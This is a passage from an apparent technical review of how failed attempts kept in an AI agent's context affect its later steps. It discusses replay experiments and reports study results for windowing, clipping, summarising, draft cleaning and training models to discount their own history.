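Traces can establish the first premise and usually the second, though not for every agent. In Vending-Bench, the agent could no longer see old failures unless it had written them down. The third premise is much harder to defend.

One reason to doubt this is that the work may get harder as a task goes on. A coding agent typically starts by reading files, which seldom fails, and ends by trying to pass tests, which often does. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) warn against a related mistake, confusing a long task with a long run. They measure a task's length by the fewest useful actions that could complete it. By this measure, buying headphones online might take eight steps. An agent that takes 50 steps on a simple task because it keeps failing one part is still doing a short task. So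 if researchers plot failures against steps taken, long runs may fail more often only because the failures made them long.

Wang and colleagues had a language model label the failures in more than 3,100 traces, using seven categories that can overlap. One category is "history error accumulation", in which earlier mistakes compound. On a sample of 40 traces, the model's labels agreed closely with those of human experts. This shows that the model and the experts can apply the categories consistently, but both could see compounding mistakes in a trace where one early error caused all the others.

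Survivorship bias is a second problem. A run usually stops when it succeeds, so the late steps in a collection of traces come mostly from runs that hadn't yet succeeded. Selecting only failed runs adds another bias. Suppose every agent runs its tests ten times, each test run has an independent 50% chance of passing, and a run counts as failed if its last result is a failure. Among the failed runs, each of the first nine results is a failure half the time, and the tenth is always a failure. Failures are therefore more common at the end, even though no result influenced any other.

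The third possibility is that one early mistake causes later failures. The agent repairing the date function might wrongly decide at step 5 that the code swaps day and month, but not run the tests until step 40. It would then fail several times in a row because of that decision. The counting error that Serval planted in a ledger had a similar lasting effect. In both cases, removing the later failures from the context would not remove the original mistake.

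More than one of these explanations can apply to the same run. Sonnet's vending run began with a mistake about deliveries, was included in the paper as an example because it went so badly, and may have become worse because Sonnet kept reading its own messages. The trace alone can't show how much each contributed.

### Replaying a run from a saved point

Lee compared runs of one model on one task, which removes differences between tasks but not differences that arise during a run. A stronger comparison would use runs that had reached the same state by different routes. For example, two coding agents might have identical files after 30 steps, though one had made and undone three failed edits and the other had made none. Both would have the same work left, so that could not explain a difference in later success. But the failed edits might not explain it either, because the agent that made them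 might have misunderstood the problem from the start.

Replays avoid this difficulty by starting from one run. The experimenter saves the agent's files and context after its third failed edit and starts many new runs from that point. Some runs keep the full record, while others have the failed edits and their results replaced with neutral text of the same length. The files stay the same. A third group keeps the edits but replaces the error messages with a neutral acknowledgement, as Gumaan did, to separate imitation from the effect of the failure. If the first group does worse than the second, the record must have caused the difference, because everything else was equal. Survivorship doesn't bias the comparison as long as the experimenter counts every new run, including those that end early.

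Lee proposes a different replay that would copy a run three-quarters of the way through. One copy would continue unchanged, while another would return to the canonical path or receive a hint to use its tools. This would test whether the path matters, but not whether earlier failures do. Using a statistical model rather than actual restarts, Lee also estimates that restarting the one-third of runs with the lowest adherence to the path at that point would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Pakhomov and colleagues did continue saved tasks with altered records, but they measured recovery from an existing mistake, not whether old failures cause new ones.

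Experimenters could also add failures to an agent's runs at random. At some steps, the harness would return a temporary error for a call that would otherwise have succeeded, then process the agent's next attempt normally. In control runs, it would add a harmless message of the same length instead. Because the failures would be assigned at random, they would be no more common on hard tasks or after early mistakes. If the runs with added failures had more errors than the control runs 20 steps later, when the temporary fault no longer affected the work, the added failures would be the cause.

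Such experiments need many runs because agents' results vary a lot. A researcher would need nearly 400 independent runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 50% to 40%. Most of these benchmarks use three or five runs per model, which is far too few to detect an effect of that size on a single task.

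## Keeping, trimming or rewriting the record of past attempts

Developers can change what an agent sees of its failures without first working out how much harm those failures do. Before each call to the model, the harness can drop, summarise or rewrite old steps. Choosing what to keep is difficult because a failed attempt left in the context warns the agent but also gives it something to imitate.

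The best argument for keeping failures in the record is that an agent that can't see them may waste its remaining attempts on things it has already tried. In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 solved fewer puzzles when it could see only its last three attempts. But an error can still mislead a model that has recognized it, which is the best argument for removing failures. GPT-OSS-20B did much worse after reading a failed draft, even in runs where it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong.

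A simple calculation shows when each argument should win. Suppose a bug has n equally likely fixes, only one of which works, and the agent has already tried f of the others. If it remembers them, its next attempt succeeds with probability 1/(n − f). If it has forgotten them, the probability is 1/n. But suppose the record also makes the agent waste a share q of its attempts copying a failed fix. Keeping the record is then better only if

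(1 − q) / (n − f) > 1 / n, which simplifies to q < f / n

If an agent has tried two of five possible fixes and both failed, the record is worth keeping unless copying those failures spoils more than 40% of later attempts. With 50 possible fixes, the limit drops to 4%. An error message that narrows down the fault rules out many fixes at once, which makes the record of that failure much more valuable.

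### One record under six treatments

Suppose the agent repairing the date function has taken five steps, two of which failed:

1. It runs the tests, and 2 of 40 fail.
2. It reads the billing code and learns that the function's output format must not change.
3. It swaps day and month, and now 5 tests fail.
4. It edits the same line again, and 5 tests still fail.
5. It reads the two tests that failed at the start and finds that both involve time zones.

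The swap is still in the file. The agent should now undo it and correct the time zone without changing the output format.

| Treatment | What the agent still sees | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | All five steps | Nothing, but it has two edits to the wrong line to copy |
| Sliding window of two steps | Steps 4 and 5 | The rule about the format, and the reason day and month are swapped |
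| Periodic clipping to one step | Step 5, plus new steps until the next clearing | The rule about the format and both failed edits |
| Summary | A few sentences, such as "swapping day and month failed" | The exact edits and errors, and anything the summary leaves out |
| Removal of its own responses | The test reports and the billing code | The edit that led to each report |
| Cleaned draft | Steps 1, 2 and 5 | Both failed edits, though their effects remain in the file |

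The agent can recover some of this by rereading files, but only if it realises that something is missing.

### Windows and periodic clearing

Sinha and colleagues tried a sliding window on their running-sum task with Gemma 3 12B. The fewer past turns the window kept, the longer the model's total stayed accurate. But the task requires only the latest total from earlier turns, so the window removed nothing the model needed.

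Wan and colleagues tested trimming on eight tasks where past steps can matter, including mazes, household jobs, online shopping and word games. Their window method showed the agent only the latest six steps. Their clipping method let the record grow to about a dozen steps and then deleted all but the latest one. Their summary method did the same but added a summary of the deleted steps. The table gives average scores out of 100.

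| Model | Full history | Window | Summary | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 71.1 |

Full history had the lowest average for all three models, although the researchers chose the best settings for each of the other methods, while full history had no settings to adjust. It harmed GPT-4o-mini much less than the other two models, and on the household and shopping tasks GPT-4o-mini did better with it than with any other method.

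The window and clipping each gave Qwen3-8B about six steps of history on average, so average length can't explain the four-point difference in score. Each clearing leaves the agent with almost nothing to copy, whereas a window always contains its latest mistakes. When the researchers kept six steps at each clearing instead of one, Qwen3-8B's average score fell to 62.1, and its maze score fell from 83 to 53. Keeping more steps also made the average record longer, which may have contributed to the drop, but the result fits the earlier finding that clipping helped agents escape a planted back-and-forth pattern.

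Clipping also takes less computation than a sliding window, which changes the start of the prompt at every step and so prevents the server from reusing its earlier computation. With clipping, the start stays the same between clearings, and the model processed its prompts two to seven times as fast.

The best amount to keep depends on the task. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, a model specialised for research scored 29.3% when each clearing kept six steps and 25.0% when it kept none. With a nine-step window, it scored 23.4%. The highest score is 4.3 and 5.9 points above the other two, roughly two to four times the standard errors of the individual scores (1.5 to 1.8 points).

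### Summaries, self-checks and cleaned drafts

Clipping did as well as summarising for Qwen3-8B and better for GPT-4o-mini, so most of the benefit of summaries in these tasks probably came from deleting the old steps. Summaries can also change when an agent commits to an answer. On BrowseComp, agents that kept only summaries answered before the step limit in 63.7% of runs, and 37.4% of those answers were right. When agents also kept their latest six steps, they answered early in 30.8% of runs, and 63.3% of those answers were right. The agents with only summaries were less selective about when to answer, but their overall score was almost the same, at 27.7% compared with 28.1%.

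Wan and colleagues then read the summaries from 15 failed runs. Ten presented uncertain claims as facts, and seven left out important routes that had already failed. One summary described a television series that "matches the criteria" but also noted that no evidence confirmed one of the criteria. They looked only at failed runs, so they can't say how often successful runs had equally poor summaries.

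Instead of shortening the record, a harness can ask the model to check it. Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. This helped Gemma 3 models early on, but the checks filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, since planted errors had not affected them even without the checks. They also sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

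Cheng and colleagues had models clean up failed drafts before using them. In one method, the model revised the draft. In the other, it first wrote a general strategy without relying on the draft, then kept only the draft's steps that were correct and useful for that strategy. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in five cases. None of these prompts told the model to check the draft while solving the problem.

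| Model and task | No draft | Failed draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, mathematics | 61.0 | 53.0 | 68.8 | 59.2 |
| Nemotron-32B, mathematics | 80.4 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 92.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, science exam | 47.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, science exam | 57.6 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, code reasoning | 67.5 | 38.3 | 49.0 | 51.8 |

Both methods usually helped, and filtering was more reliable. But across six models, three tasks and both methods, a cleaned draft beat no draft in only 8 of 36 comparisons. Cleaning also at least doubles the compute, so in most of these cases deleting the draft and starting again would have worked better and used less compute. Some of filtering's benefit may come from the new strategy, which gives the model a second approach to the problem.

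Revision did especially badly on the science exam. A model has to read a draft before revising it, so the draft can mislead the model just as it would if the model were writing a new solution.

### Removing the model's own replies

A harness can also keep everything the user wrote and delete what the model wrote. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* on real chatbot conversations, using GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models. GPT-5 compared the new replies with replies based on the full conversation. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often improved the new replies. Replacing the earlier replies with a placeholder reduced quality slightly, and deleting the user's messages as well reduced it a lot.

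Trimming the record may do less harm in chats than in agents' work. In Huang and colleagues' data, 36.4% of users' later messages made sense without any of the earlier conversation, whereas an agent's next step usually depends on earlier ones.

The model's earlier replies sometimes made later ones worse. In one case, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method, then asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that belonged only to the first method, which introduced a bug. A language model judged that 104 of GPT-5.2's 729 replies had problems of this kind. For 96 of these, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. None of the new answers had the problem, so length alone didn't cause it. This result is unsurprising, though, because the model could hardly carry over details from replies that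 had been removed.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on automatically graded tasks. A simulated user revealed each task over several messages. The researchers then replayed the same messages with every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Across five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, this raised the average score by 2.7 points.

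Results varied widely around the average. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that involved writing tool calls and fell by 13.3 points on tasks that involved writing a program. A likely reason for the drop is that an earlier draft of a program contains work the model can build on. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points on average, while the other four models gained.

To test whether the shorter context explained the gain, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In the 264 conversations tested both ways, the gain was 6.9 points with the short replacement and 6.8 with the long one, so the content of the original replies must have mattered. But those replies were mostly guesses the model made before it had all the information, and nobody had told it which were wrong. The experiment is good evidence that a model's own text can mislead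 it, but it did not test how a model reacts to being told that it failed.

On tasks graded only as right or wrong, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). Some of these results would have changed anyway. When the researchers ran 60 selected edits three times each, 17 had inconsistent effects, even with sampling randomness set to its minimum.

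### Training a model to discount its record

Deleting text can lose information, so an alternative is to keep the text and train the model to rely on it less. Wan and colleagues had a model choose its next action twice from the same situation, once with its full history and once with only the latest steps. They then used direct preference optimisation to make the action it chose with only the latest steps more likely, without needing to know which action was better.

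This training raised Qwen3-8B's average from 68.9 to 72.5 with clipping and from 54.4 to 59.0 with full history. The trained model with full history still did worse than the untrained model with clipping. The training hardly changed Llama 3.1 8B's results in either setting. Qwen3-8B's gain with full history may have been modest because the training prompts contained only the short history, so the model was never trained to ignore a long one.

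Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again after finding an error in a draft. In 40,000 training examples, the model judged a draft incorrect and then solved the problem without mentioning the draft. In another 40,000, it approved a correct draft and reused the answer. Training raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems when shown a failed draft from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% without a draft. On three other sets of competition problems, it gained only 2 to 7 points and remained more than 20 points below its score without a draft. It also became worse at using correct drafts, even though half of the training examples showed it doing so.

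*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on tasks that a user reveals bit by bit. The model could see its earlier replies when it wrote each new one, and the training moved it towards what it would have written without them. Its accuracy rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, about halfway to its accuracy when it received the whole task at once. The training target for the final answer also included a tidy restatement of the whole task, so the gain doesn't come only from discounting earlier replies.

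### Reusing successful traces

If agents imitate what is in their context, developers can exploit this by filling the context with successes. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) saved every trace in which an agent running GPT-4o-mini solved a training task. On new tasks, their program searched this collection before each decision and showed the agent the most similar examples.

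The agent's success rate was higher than with a small fixed set of examples written by people, rising from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld's household tasks, from 55% to 64% on a crafting game, and from 75% to 79% on database queries. Allowing the original agent two or three attempts at each task would have raised its success rate by about as much.

Some successful traces made the agent worse, because an agent can make a bad decision and still finish the task. To find them, Sarukkai and colleagues scored each trace by what happened when the program used it as an example:

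Q = (uses during tasks that succeeded) / (all uses)

If the program showed a trace 12 times during a task that succeeded and 4 times during one that failed, Q is 12/16, or 0.75. A trace can score well just because the program tends to use it on easy tasks. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing only traces that solved the same training task and keeping the one with the highest score. This raised the success rate on the crafting game to 72%. Keeping the lowest-scoring traces instead gave worse results on both that game and ALFWorld.

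Chance also affected the collections. Five runs of the same procedure produced agents with noticeably different success rates, because the first few successes influenced which tasks the agent solved next and how it solved them. On ALFWorld, the researchers therefore grew five collections in parallel and regularly replaced the worst with a copy of the best. Together with the scoring, this brought the success rate to 93%.

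The study by Sarukkai and colleagues doesn't show how agents respond to success itself, because the examples came from other tasks and the agent gained examples that were more relevant as well as successful. They left out failed traces because a failed run usually contains some good steps, and it is hard to tell which steps to imitate. They didn't measure whether an agent that sees only successes becomes overconfident.

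### What trimming loses

Trimming fails when a late step depends on an early one that the agent can no longer see. Wan and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on each of 50 household tasks 16 times with clipping and 16 times with a six-step window. The success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points on ten tasks, and clipping did better on nine of them. In one, the agent had to inspect several objects in turn and remember which ones it had checked. With clipping, it could sometimes see eleven steps, enough to keep track, but with the window it never saw more than six. Both methods would fail on a task that requires a fact from 50 steps earlier.

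An agent may also repeat a failed attempt that is missing from its record. In the date-function example, an agent that has lost steps 3 and 4 sees five failing tests and a suspicious line that handles day and month, and it might well edit that line again. Deleting the failed edits from the record also doesn't undo them in the code. For the same reason, agents did worse when Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote a record to hide an error that was still in the planning grid.

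A harness could avoid both problems by deleting the right steps, but a step's age is a poor guide to whether it should be deleted. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, and replaced one earlier reply at a time. On average, 31.5% of the replacements improved the final result, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% made it worse. The effect of replacing a reply had almost no relation to its distance from the end of the conversation.

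Huang and colleagues built a simple filter that predicts, from the user's message and the conversation so far, whether GPT-5.2 needs its earlier replies. The filter kept over 99% of the performance of full history but saved only 13% of the tokens. Li and colleagues suggest training a finer filter on the measured effect of removing each reply, but they haven't built one, and their conversations were much shorter than an agent's work on a long task.
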